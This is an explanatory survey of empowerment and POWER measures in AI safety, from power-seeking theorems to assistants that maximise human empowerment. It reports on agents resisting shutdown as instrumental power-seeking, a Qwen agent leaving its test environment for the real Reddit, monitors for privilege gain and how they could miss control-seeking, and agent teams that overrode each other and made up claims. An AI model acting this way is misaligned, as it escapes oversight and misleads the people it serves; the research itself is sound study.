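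The two measures also treat time differently. For example, two restaurants might each serve two starters and two desserts, but one offers them only as two set menus, while the other lets diners combine them freely. At each course, a diner in either restaurant can get either of two dishes, so empowerment, which depends only on a single future moment, is 1 bit in both. POWER is higher in the second restaurant, because the diner can choose the best starter and the best dessert independently. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adapted to cover whole sequences of states.

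However, POWER does not solve the power-cut button problem. If each state's reward is drawn independently, a button with two final outcomes gives the same POWER whether it controls one lamp or a million homes.

### From optimal policies to trained systems

Turner and colleagues stressed that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. The theorems describe agents that act perfectly and see the full state of the world, while trained systems usually do neither. The theorems also count all rearrangements of a reward function equally, but developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues replied that it may still be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

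Later theorems relaxed some of these assumptions. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to many kinds of decision-maker, including non-optimal ones, as long as a designer can redirect them from one goal to another. Another result covers trained agents, but assumes that training gives them a goal consistent with the rewards they received. Turner has since warned that reward is not what trained systems optimise. Training uses reward to adjust the network that chooses actions, and the finished network need not pursue reward.

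Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even a sound theorem of this kind would not be enough to support the argument for catastrophe, because power can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet few people would rob a bank even if they were sure to get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. The argument has to show that AI systems would pursue power so single-mindedly that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. As evidence that they might not, Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question doesn't establish how it would act during a long task.

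Tarsney defends part of the original idea. Power is useful for most goals, but knowing this often doesn't help predict what an agent will do, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, a medical licence and a pilot's licence open up different possibilities, and neither clearly gives more power. The prediction that an agent will seek power is stronger when it has a good chance of gaining near-total control, because such control would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives. If Tarsney is right, the theorems do little to help predict behaviour in today's routine tasks, but are more informative about the extreme cases that worry safety researchers most.

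### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

These arguments don't show how much control real AI systems have. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tried to measure it in agents that read text and respond with actions, such as clicking a link. They wanted a measure of general ability that didn't require people to write and grade tasks, and that might reveal abilities the usual tests miss.

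Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between an agent's action and a randomly chosen later state, averaged over the situations the agent encounters. It depends on what the agent actually does, so it is not a channel capacity. Someone who never leaves an unlocked room has high empowerment in the original sense but low effective empowerment.

This is hard to calculate from text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Song and colleagues used a language model to convert each text into numbers that reflect its meaning. They also trained networks to recognise which later observation actually followed from a given situation, both with and without knowing the agent's action. The more it helps to know the action, the higher the effective empowerment.

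Song and colleagues checked their method against exact calculations in a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. The two methods ranked states in a similar order, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agents with higher effective empowerment also tended to earn more reward. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the puzzle.

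The results were less consistent on WebArena, a more realistic set of simulated websites, where Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. Effective empowerment closely followed reward on three of the four kinds of site, but the correlation for the pooled results was only 0.39. The two had no clear relationship on shopping sites, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating. On a copy of Reddit, Qwen's empowerment score was higher than its performance warranted. In about 40% of its runs it had left the test environment, often for the real Reddit, where it reached many pages unrelated to its task.

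In the test most relevant to safety, an agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could manage an online shop. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative score reflects estimation error. Song and colleagues suggest that monitors could use such jumps in score to spot an agent gaining access or privileges, without a predefined list of forbidden actions.

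The task required the login, though, so the test showed that the measure can detect a gain in control, but not that it can tell a permitted gain from a forbidden one. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. The measure could also miss the most worrying case, an agent that always takes the same step to gain control, whatever its instructions. Its action in that situation would never vary, so the mutual information would be 0 however much control the step gave it.

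*SysAdmin* (2026) instead uses language models to judge an agent's commands and reasoning. Five judges check for self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. They also receive the agent's instructions, so they can distinguish installing a monitoring tool on request from installing one unprompted, which a score in bits cannot do. The judges tended to flag too much, so the researchers had to correct their verdicts against human ratings.

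In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used effective empowerment to measure harm to people instead of the power of an AI. They simulated an assistant helping one person in grid worlds while a bystander pursued separate goals, and measured the bystander's loss of effective empowerment. The bystander lost some in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Relative reachability could miss this kind of harm. If an assistant carries a bystander everywhere, the bystander can still reach every place, but their own actions no longer determine where they go.

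### From a drive to a hazard

Safety researchers kept the idea of measuring an agent's control without knowing its goal, but changed what counts as control. In Klyubin and colleagues' formula for empowerment, S is a sensor reading. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, 2026) describe the same formula with S as a state of the world. Engineers had already made this change for convenience, but safety is a stronger reason for it. If a factory robot leaks a gas it cannot detect, it has no empowerment over the leak in the original sense, yet people need to know about the leak.

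The change also removed much of what made empowerment a theory of embodied agents. An agent could estimate the original measure through its own sensors, but POWER requires a description of every state of the world and how each leads to the next, which a designer might have but an animal would not.

Klyubin and colleagues originally proposed empowerment as something an agent might maximise for its own sake, with self-preservation as a useful result. In Turner and colleagues' theorem, the agent has some other goal and avoids shutdown because it must keep running to achieve that goal. Gaining control is then a side effect of pursuing almost any goal, and researchers measure that control in order to limit it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that researchers also need to measure how much power people keep as AI systems take on more human work.

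## How did human empowerment become a goal for AI assistants?

Designers can also have a robot maximise a person's empowerment instead of its own. The formula stays the same but uses the person's actions and sensors, and the robot chooses what to do to increase the result. Suppose a person stands on the open grid described earlier, with a heavy block on each of the four neighbouring cells. The person can only stay put, so their 1-step empowerment is 0 bits. The robot can raise this to 1 bit by dragging one block away, or to 2.32 bits by clearing all four. This improves the robot's score, although it gains nothing itself and has no information about where the person wants to go.

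Safety researchers worried about AI systems seeking empowerment for themselves, but artificial life researchers proposed making AI systems helpful by having them seek empowerment for humans instead. Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani suggested this at a 2014 workshop as a way to achieve Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and Salge and Polani developed it in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*.

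### Three channels for three laws

Asimov's fictional laws, from 1942, require a robot not to injure a person or let one come to harm through inaction, to obey orders unless this would break the first law, and to protect itself unless this would break either of the others. Salge and Polani accepted the laws' aims of safety, compliance and robustness, but doubted that a robot could follow the laws as written. To obey a rule against harm, a robot has to know what counts as harm, which even lawyers dispute. They also thought an emergency stop was too crude a safeguard, because a robot can hurt people by stopping in the middle of a vital task.

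Their replacement measures three channels. In the table, A stands for the robot's actions and S for its later sensor readings, while Aₕ and Sₕ stand for the person's.

| Measure | Formula | Law it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | max I(Aₕ; Sₕ) | First: protect people |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | max I(Aₕ; S) | Second: obey people |
| Robot empowerment | max I(A; S) | Third: protect itself |

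For all three measures, the robot chooses its own actions to raise the value. Salge and Polani illustrated each measure with simulations of a robot and a person moving around a room.

The human empowerment scenario adds a laser beam that stops the person but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. This result does not require a rule about lasers. The benefit appears only when the person is close enough to the beam to cross it within the time considered. Standing right beside the person gives a low value, because the robot gets in the way. Far from the person, the robot's position does not affect the person's empowerment, so the measure gives the robot no guidance.

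In another simulation, a safety shutdown turns the robot off whenever it is too close to the person. The robot's own empowerment is zero inside that distance, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from people. But transfer empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, because there the person can stop the robot, or leave it running, by stepping forward or back. The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani conclude that control over a shared part of the world is limited, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The result also bears on the off-switch problem, since a robot that maximises transfer empowerment has some reason to stay where a person can stop it.

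A robot can also raise transfer empowerment by responding reliably to people. When Salge and Polani had the robot mirror the person's movements, transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot could see the person. Any consistent response carries the same information, so a robot that always moved the opposite way would do just as well. The person could learn to steer such a robot with gestures, but Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is a long way from obeying spoken orders.

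The three measures can conflict, and ranking them in strict order of priority does not resolve this. A robot that put human empowerment first would never attend to the other two, because it could almost always find some tiny gain in human empowerment to pursue. Salge and Polani conjecture that human empowerment might be sufficient on its own over a long enough horizon, because a robot that breaks down can no longer help anyone. If they are right, the problem of instrumental convergence returns, since a robot that protects itself to preserve a person's options might also resist being switched off for the same reason.

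Salge and Polani state several other limits. The robot has to find the person, know what they can do, and model how they sense the results. If the model of their senses includes only their position, the robot will protect only their freedom to move. A robot that looks a few moments ahead might stop a bullet or prevent a fall, but it would count only the downside of a restriction whose benefits come years later, as with environmental laws. And because the calculation still fixes each sequence of actions in advance, it leaves out how people and robots react to each other along the way. Salge and Polani did not present the measures as a complete guide to ethical behaviour, and treated them as secondary to the robot's main job.

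### A game companion that avoided its player

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, had already combined three such measures in a video game. The player moves through rooms and corridors and shoots enemies, with help from a computer-controlled companion. Programmers usually script companions by hand, and the scripts fail when the game changes. Guckelsberger and colleagues wanted a companion that would keep the player alive, support the player and keep itself alive without such a script. It chose the action with the highest expected value of:

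0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × companion's empowerment

Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can influence the player's sensors. Salge and Polani later preferred to measure influence in the other direction, because a robot that seeks influence over what a person senses has an incentive to take control away from that person.

The companion looked two moves ahead. When an enemy was about to kill the player, the companion shot the enemy, even if it posed no threat to the companion. A dead player has no empowerment, so the formula produced this behavior without a specific rule for it. But at first the companion ignored injuries that would not kill the player within two moves, because injured characters in the game can act as well as healthy ones. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by having the companion assume that a character's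 actions become less reliable as its health falls, so that every wound lowers empowerment.

The transfer term kept the companion close to the player. If the companion had maximised only its own empowerment, it would have stayed in the middle of a room, because a narrow corridor offers few options. With the transfer term, it followed the player through the corridor and tended to stand diagonally from the player to avoid blocking the way.

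Sometimes, though, the companion fled from the player. Its predictions treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely, including shooting the companion, so any position in the player's line of fire looked dangerous. Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by adding an assumption they call trust, under which the companion's predictions leave out any player action that would probably reduce the companion's empowerment to zero. The companion then no longer had a reason to avoid standing in front of the player.

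The companion's own empowerment had the smallest of the three weights, but it still drove the companion away from the player it was supposed to help, so even a little self-interest can cause trouble. The trust assumption doesn't remove this conflict. It leaves one kind of threat out of the calculation, so it would fail with a player who did intend to shoot.

In the hardest scene, enemies threatened the companion and the player at once. If the player could survive a hit, the companion first dodged, let the player take the wound, and then killed the player's attacker. If the next hit would kill the player, the companion sacrificed itself. These choices are sensible, but Guckelsberger and colleagues tested only a few scenes of their own design, with no human players, and found the weights by trial and error. A sequel, *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), reversed the sign on the player's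 empowerment to produce enemies, so the same measure can drive an adversary as well as a helper.

### Assistance without guessing the goal

Alignment researchers had usually tried to make an assistant helpful by having it work out what a person wants. In an assistance game, a standard model of this approach, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The assistant watches what the person does, infers the goal and helps achieve it. This can go wrong because people make mistakes, change their minds and do not always know what they want. The designer also has to decide which goals the assistant should consider, and may leave out the right one.

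Human empowerment seems to avoid the problem, since more options help with most goals. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, including Polani, brought the idea into machine learning in *AvE* (2020). They argued that it also leaves people in charge of what they do. If heavy objects block someone's way down a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry them through. Both get the person to the other end, but only clearing the path increases what they can do for themselves.

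Du and colleagues compared the two approaches in a grid world where an assistant could move blocks that trapped a simulated person. In some trials the goal-inferring assistant treated every cell as a possible goal, and in others only two cells, which might or might not include the real one. The empowerment assistant considered no goals and estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random sequences of moves and counting the different situations they ended in. The table gives the results of 100 trials for each condition.

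| Assistant | Success, person in corner | Success, person in centre | Average steps, person in centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers goal, two candidates including the right one | 100% | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers goal, two candidates without the right one | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers goal, every cell a candidate | 90% | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises human empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

The average step counts exclude failed runs. When the assistant had a short, correct list of goals, inference was the better method, succeeding equally often in about half as many steps. Otherwise, inference often failed because the assistant put a block on the real goal and the person waited beside it. Since the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more and left the block there until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block to give the person more room. The simulated person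 made this failure more likely, because a real one would probably point at the block or complain.

Du and colleagues then tested real people on Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Exact empowerment took too long to compute, so they simulated ten random flights from the current state and used the spread of final positions as a rough substitute. Twenty people played 50 games with a copilot that received this score as a bonus and 50 with one that did not. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the bonus and 17% without it.

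The copilot with the bonus mostly slowed and steadied the craft, although nobody had told it to. But the experiment is limited evidence for goal-free assistance, because both copilots also received a reward for landing in the right place, and the bonus worked best when its weight was very small. When the weight was too high, the copilot kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing. The substitute measure also did not strictly measure the player's empowerment, since the player and the copilot controlled the same craft. Players rated their sense of control at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not statistically significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they had asked.

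### Measuring choice from behaviour

Du and colleagues needed a simulator to work out what a person could do. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted an assistant that could learn by observation instead. They started from instrumental convergence, which safety researchers usually treat as a danger. They reasoned that an assistant that secures widely useful means for someone else will probably help that person, whatever their goal. They took the ability to reach many future states as the most general of these means and called it choice.

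Franzmeyer and colleagues defined choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the other agent, the leader, can reach in a set number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the state the leader ends up in, so it also reflects how likely each state is. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action. They found only this last measure practical in large environments.

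Franzmeyer and colleagues tested immediate choice in two games. In the first, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. An assistant rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well as one that shared the leader's reward for apples. In the second, a game of tag, pursuers caught the leader 7.55 times per episode when it had no helpers. Three helpers that shared the leader's reward reduced this only slightly, to 6.94, but three that maximised the leader's choice reduced it to 2.87 by shielding the leader. The researchers suggest that the choice score was easier to learn from because it changed at every moment, whereas the leader's own reward changed mainly when the leader was caught.

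Immediate choice is a weak measure of control because it rises whenever behaviour becomes less predictable. Entropy is high both for a leader with several good escape routes and for one that is confused and acting at random. The method therefore assumes that the leader chooses better actions more often, as Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge. They also read the leader's action probabilities directly from its program, whereas an assistant would have to estimate a person's. In small grid worlds, they found settings in which maximising choice did not help the leader.

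In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained an assistant to maximise a person's effective empowerment, a measure that Song and colleagues later applied to language-model agents. The assistant's reward is how much knowing the person's latest action improves predictions of later states, which the assistant can learn to estimate from experience. It adds up this reward over time, so it can accept a low reward now to put the person in a better position later.

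Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and what people want:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

The left side is the person's reward, averaged over possible goals. On the right, β measures how reliably the person picks better actions, and e is the constant, approximately 2.718. Raising effective empowerment therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for this average reward. The proof requires a long horizon, a world in which the person can reach every state, and goals spread evenly over all those states. Real goals aren't spread evenly, since people care a great deal about a few outcomes and not at all about most. The result is also an average, so it guarantees nothing for any particular person.

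In the blocks world, the new method and Du and colleagues' method ended up performing equally well with two blocks. With five or more, the new method did much better, and the older one did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, using a program trained to imitate people as the human cook. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with their assistant, 39 with an assistant that inferred the person's reward, and 5 with Du and colleagues' method. But the team scored 69 with a random assistant, so both rival methods did worse than random help in that kitchen, and the comparison is weak evidence of how well good goal inference would work. Myers and colleagues did not test the method with real people.

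They also describe a case in which empowerment is the wrong objective. A couple who have a child will have fewer options for holidays, but nobody would want an assistant to prevent them from having children. Someone must also decide whose empowerment counts, since an assistant that helps one person can take control away from others, as Yang and colleagues found with bystanders.

### Training language models to leave decisions to people

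Programmers often use assistants that suggest the next piece of code. A long suggestion may start well but then build on a wrong guess about what the programmer intends, and the programmer has to find and fix the mistake. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used empowerment to teach an assistant when to stop. They wanted it to write the predictable parts and leave the real decisions to the programmer.

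The Empower method cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows, up to each possible stopping point. It keeps the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold, and trains the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop. For example, after the opening of a loop, the next few symbols may be almost certain, but what the loop should do is less certain.

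The connection to empowerment is an inequality:

I(next text; later program) ≤ H(next text)

If the next piece of text is easy to predict, its entropy is low, so the programmer's act of typing it can have little effective empowerment. The assistant can then write it without taking much control away. But text that is hard to predict does not always have high empowerment, since a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. Empower therefore finds places where the programmer's next step is uncertain, but that step does not always have much effect on the program.

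Ellis and colleagues trained the assistants on solutions to 4,138 programming problems, all written by another language model, so the training used no human behaviour. They first tested the assistants on 554 new problems, with a language model standing in for the programmer. The best result came from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with which the simulated programmer succeeded more than twice as often as with the strongest alternative. Some of the alternatives were trained to write suggestions of a fixed length, so the improvement did not come only from making suggestions shorter.

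Eighteen people then tried the trained Llama assistant and an untrained version whose suggestions had a length limit, without knowing which was which.

| Result | Empower | Untrained, with length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
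| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted less. The study measured what they liked and accepted, not how much control they had over the finished program, so it doesn't clearly show that the assistant empowered them. It also used a much looser threshold for suggestions, requiring a probability of at least 1 in 16 rather than the roughly 80% required in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues expect the approach to carry over to writing and to agents that act on a user's behalf, but they tested it only on competition-style programming problems. They also warn that training an assistant to maximise its own empowerment, rather than the user's, would create a power-seeking agent.

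*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses empowerment in a looser sense to study ordinary conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. If a user asks Claude to make a value judgement for them, answering directly counts as potentially disempowering, but pointing them back to their own values does not. The researchers examined a preference model, which developers train to predict the responses people will like and then use as a reward. Optimising for its scores did not reduce disempowering responses or increase them much. One likely reason is that people often enjoy having someone else decide for them, at least in the short term. The researchers therefore suggest explicitly adding empowerment to the training signal.

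Such a signal would need a reliable judge. In *Who's in Charge?*, the language model that classified the responses sometimes gave different labels to identical advice because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained on those labels could learn to add the phrase and change nothing else. Adding the phrase would not increase channel capacity, but channel capacity also doesn't measure the harm the study examines, because a person who hands every decision to a chatbot can still act in as many ways as before.

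### How the original assumptions changed

Klyubin and colleagues had measured what an agent could do, and counted only the effects it could sense. Work on the game companion and on Salge and Polani's robot applied both assumptions to a person. Later researchers dropped one or both.

| Work | Actions that count | What the score depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Guckelsberger and colleagues | Possible | What the player can sense |
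| Salge and Polani | Possible | What the person or robot can sense |
| Du and colleagues | Possible, from random samples | Final state of the world, or spread of final positions |
| Franzmeyer and colleagues, in the larger games | Actual | Unpredictability of the next action |
| Myers and colleagues | Actual | Later states of the world |
| Ellis and colleagues | Actual | Unpredictability of the next text |

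If a measure of empowerment leaves out the person's senses, an assistant can get credit for options the person does not know about. For example, quietly unlocking a door may raise a measure based on the state of the world, even though the person still believes the door is locked. Scoring the person's actual behaviour instead gives the assistant no reason to keep a door open if the person never uses it, so it gives up the preparedness that was the main attraction of the original measure.

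The formula still contains no goal, which is why it attracted alignment researchers, although Du and colleagues also needed a task reward for their lander. The horizon ranges from a single action in Franzmeyer and colleagues' games to the long run in Myers and colleagues' theorem. The body matters less in the later work, and in the coding experiments the person's entire environment is a text file.

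Empowerment was assumed to be something an agent could estimate from its own experience, but this assumption no longer holds when an assistant estimates a human's empowerment. The assistant doesn't have to work out what people want, but it does have to work out what they can do and what they would notice, which is easier in a grid world than in a home or an office.

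## What goes wrong when an assistant maximises human empowerment?

Maximising a person's empowerment can go wrong even if the assistant knows exactly what the person can do and what they would notice. Empowerment is measured in bits, and this measure does not account for whether the person wants any of the outcomes, what happens to anyone else, or how well the person copes with so many choices.

### Influence over things nobody cares about

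Suppose someone is in a locked room with a panel of ten switches, each controlling a lamp that makes no difference to them. The panel has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so it gives the person 10 bits of empowerment. A single working door switch gives 1 bit. If an assistant can connect only the panel or the door switch, and looks ahead only to the next moment, it will connect the panel.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues made this worry precise by relating empowerment to two other quantities. Attainment power measures how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if they pursued it. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and everything that then happens, or how much an observer of the events would learn about what the person was after. The quantities form a chain:

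minimum set by attainment power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

To see why the first link holds, suppose a person wants one of two things and an interface delivers the right one nine times in ten. An observer who guesses the goal from what the person got will be right at least nine times in ten. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into bits, goal revelation is then at least 0.53 bits, the same as for the lamp that was wrong one time in ten. If every failure instead produces a result that fits neither goal, such as an error message, the observer knows which results to ignore, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

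The next link holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot carry more information about the goal than about the actions. Directed information measures the actions' influence on events and, unlike ordinary mutual information, leaves out the person's reactions to what has just happened. Empowerment is the maximum directed information that any way of behaving could produce, so the person's actual behaviour cannot produce more.

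None of these links holds in reverse. In one example, a robot decides which of two interfaces a person can use for the next three steps. The first is a board of seven toggles. At each step the person can flip one toggle or do nothing, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 different histories. The second lets the person reach any one of four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which allows only 4 × 3 + 1 = 13.

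| What the robot leaves working | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of reaching the chosen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven toggles | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Access to four goals | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that maximises empowerment will choose the toggles, and adding more toggles widens the gap in empowerment without limit. The choice is the same if we count only final states, as Klyubin and colleagues did, because the toggle board can end in 64 states (6 bits) and the other interface in five (2.32 bits).

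Goal revelation gets this case right but fails in another. Suppose someone secretly swaps the two buttons on the interface that worked nine times in ten, and the person keeps pressing the one that used to be correct. They now never get what they want, but an observer can identify their goal as easily as before by assuming they wanted the other outcome, so goal revelation is still 0.9 bits. Empowerment does not change either, for the same reason that a lamp wired backwards still carries a full bit. A real person would probably notice the swap after a few tries, so the example matters most for choices people make only once, or whose results they learn too late.

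Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, to find out how often the measures disagree in environments not designed to separate them. In each state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the guaranteed minimum 0.274. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of the environments, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

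Empowerment was therefore a reasonable guide in these worlds, but they contained no irrelevant outcomes or swapped buttons. Most outcomes in ordinary life are irrelevant, so the toggle board is less artificial than it looks. Someone who wants a clean room, for example, does not care where each speck of dust ends up.

### Harm to other people

An assistant that maximises one person's empowerment has no reason to consider anyone else's. Yang and colleagues ran their bystander experiments in 400 random layouts of a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. Whenever the user or the bystander reached a goal, they received a new one. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less effective empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

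| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants harmed the bystander in several ways. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared, because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less reason to stop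 those movements, because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

Empowerment did better than goal inference in every row, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two assistants that could move any box. Harm to bystanders is therefore a problem for any assistant that serves only one person, and switching to goal inference would not solve it. The percentages include any loss of control, however small, so they measure how often bystanders lost control but not how much they lost.

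An obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals, and nobody knows how to weight the two people's empowerment.

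Similar trouble arises when each person has their own assistant. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of AI agents, in which each agent served one user, with a single agent that served all the users. The users shared resources such as a calendar or a budget. The teams produced worse results for the group in every setting, even when the agents could talk to each other. In the personal-assistant setting, the single agent fulfilled a targeted request about twice as often as the teams did. Agents in teams stalled, overrode each other's actions and made up claims. The study measured outcomes rather than empowerment, but it suggests that giving each person a loyal assistant can leave the group worse off.

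### Losing power a little at a time

People could also lose power without any single assistant doing much harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being needed. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, that reason would weaken.

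In this scenario, people could lose influence without any AI system seizing power, even if each system followed its designers' intentions. They might become richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. A measure of each person's everyday options could therefore rise during the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

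This worry is one reason for measuring the power that people keep. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that uses records of how people use a system to compare how often they get what they are pursuing with how often they would get it by chance. With four equally likely goals, people would succeed 25% of the time by chance. A success rate of 90% guarantees at least 1.37 bits of goal revelation out of a possible 2. If the success rate fell to 60%, the guaranteed minimum would drop to 0.40 bits.

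A system that always delivered the wrong thing would still score 0.42 bits, so anyone using this check also needs to confirm that people succeed more often than chance. The researchers also warn against using the score as a reward, because training a system to raise its own score would corrupt the measurement.

### Mistakes, fairness and time

Empowerment does not account for human error. Because it is a channel capacity, adding an option can never lower it. A menu of 1,000 dishes gives a diner 9.97 bits even if they cannot find the dish they want. By this measure, a gate at the top of the stairs only takes an option away from a toddler, who could in principle choose not to fall. An assistant needs to know that toddlers make mistakes to recognise that the gate is helpful.

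Adding up people's empowerment raises a fairness problem. Someone whose options increase from 1,000 to 2,000 gains 1 bit, and someone whose options fall from two to one loses 1 bit. The total stays the same, even though the second person no longer has any choice.

A longer time horizon lets an assistant account for delayed harm, but it can also give the assistant a reason to stop people from using their options. For example, money in savings keeps many purchases possible, and spending it rules some of them out. An assistant concerned only with future options would discourage the person from ever buying anything.

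### Counting goals instead of outcomes

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an objective meant to avoid these failures, and revised it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). It replaces empowerment with attainment power. A goal is any set of states that a person might want, such as all those in which they are outdoors. The robot doesn't try to work out which goal the person has. Instead, it calculates their capability, C, for every goal g on a list, starting from the current state s:

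- C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies the goal.
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without satisfying it.
- Otherwise, C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

The average depends on the robot's model of how the person would behave if they wanted g. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so goals that take longer to reach count for less. With γ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.99³, or about 0.97.

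The person's attainment power combines these capabilities:

attainment power = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, added up over all goals g

The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee, and a person might want either. Leaving delay aside, the two measures compare as follows:

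| How the machine behaves | Chance of getting tea / coffee when wanted | Empowerment (bits) | Attainment power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serves the right drink | 100% / 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Serves the wrong drink one time in ten | 90% / 90% | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Always serves tea | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Serves a drink at random | 50% / 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Has swapped buttons, and the person doesn't know | 0% / 0% | 1 | −∞ |

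In the second row, for example, the calculation is log₂(0.9² + 0.9²) = 0.70. The exponent 2 was chosen partly to put the random machine as far below zero as the working machine is above it. This is a convention, and someone might reasonably say that the person has no power in either the third row or the fourth. The difference in the last row matters more, because only attainment power distinguishes the swapped buttons from working ones.

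To combine the power of several people, Heitzig and Potham use:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × attainment power), added up over all people

A larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit of power each and ξ = 1. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses their last bit, their term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and P is negative however much the other gains. The robot therefore has a reason not to take away one person's last choice to benefit another.

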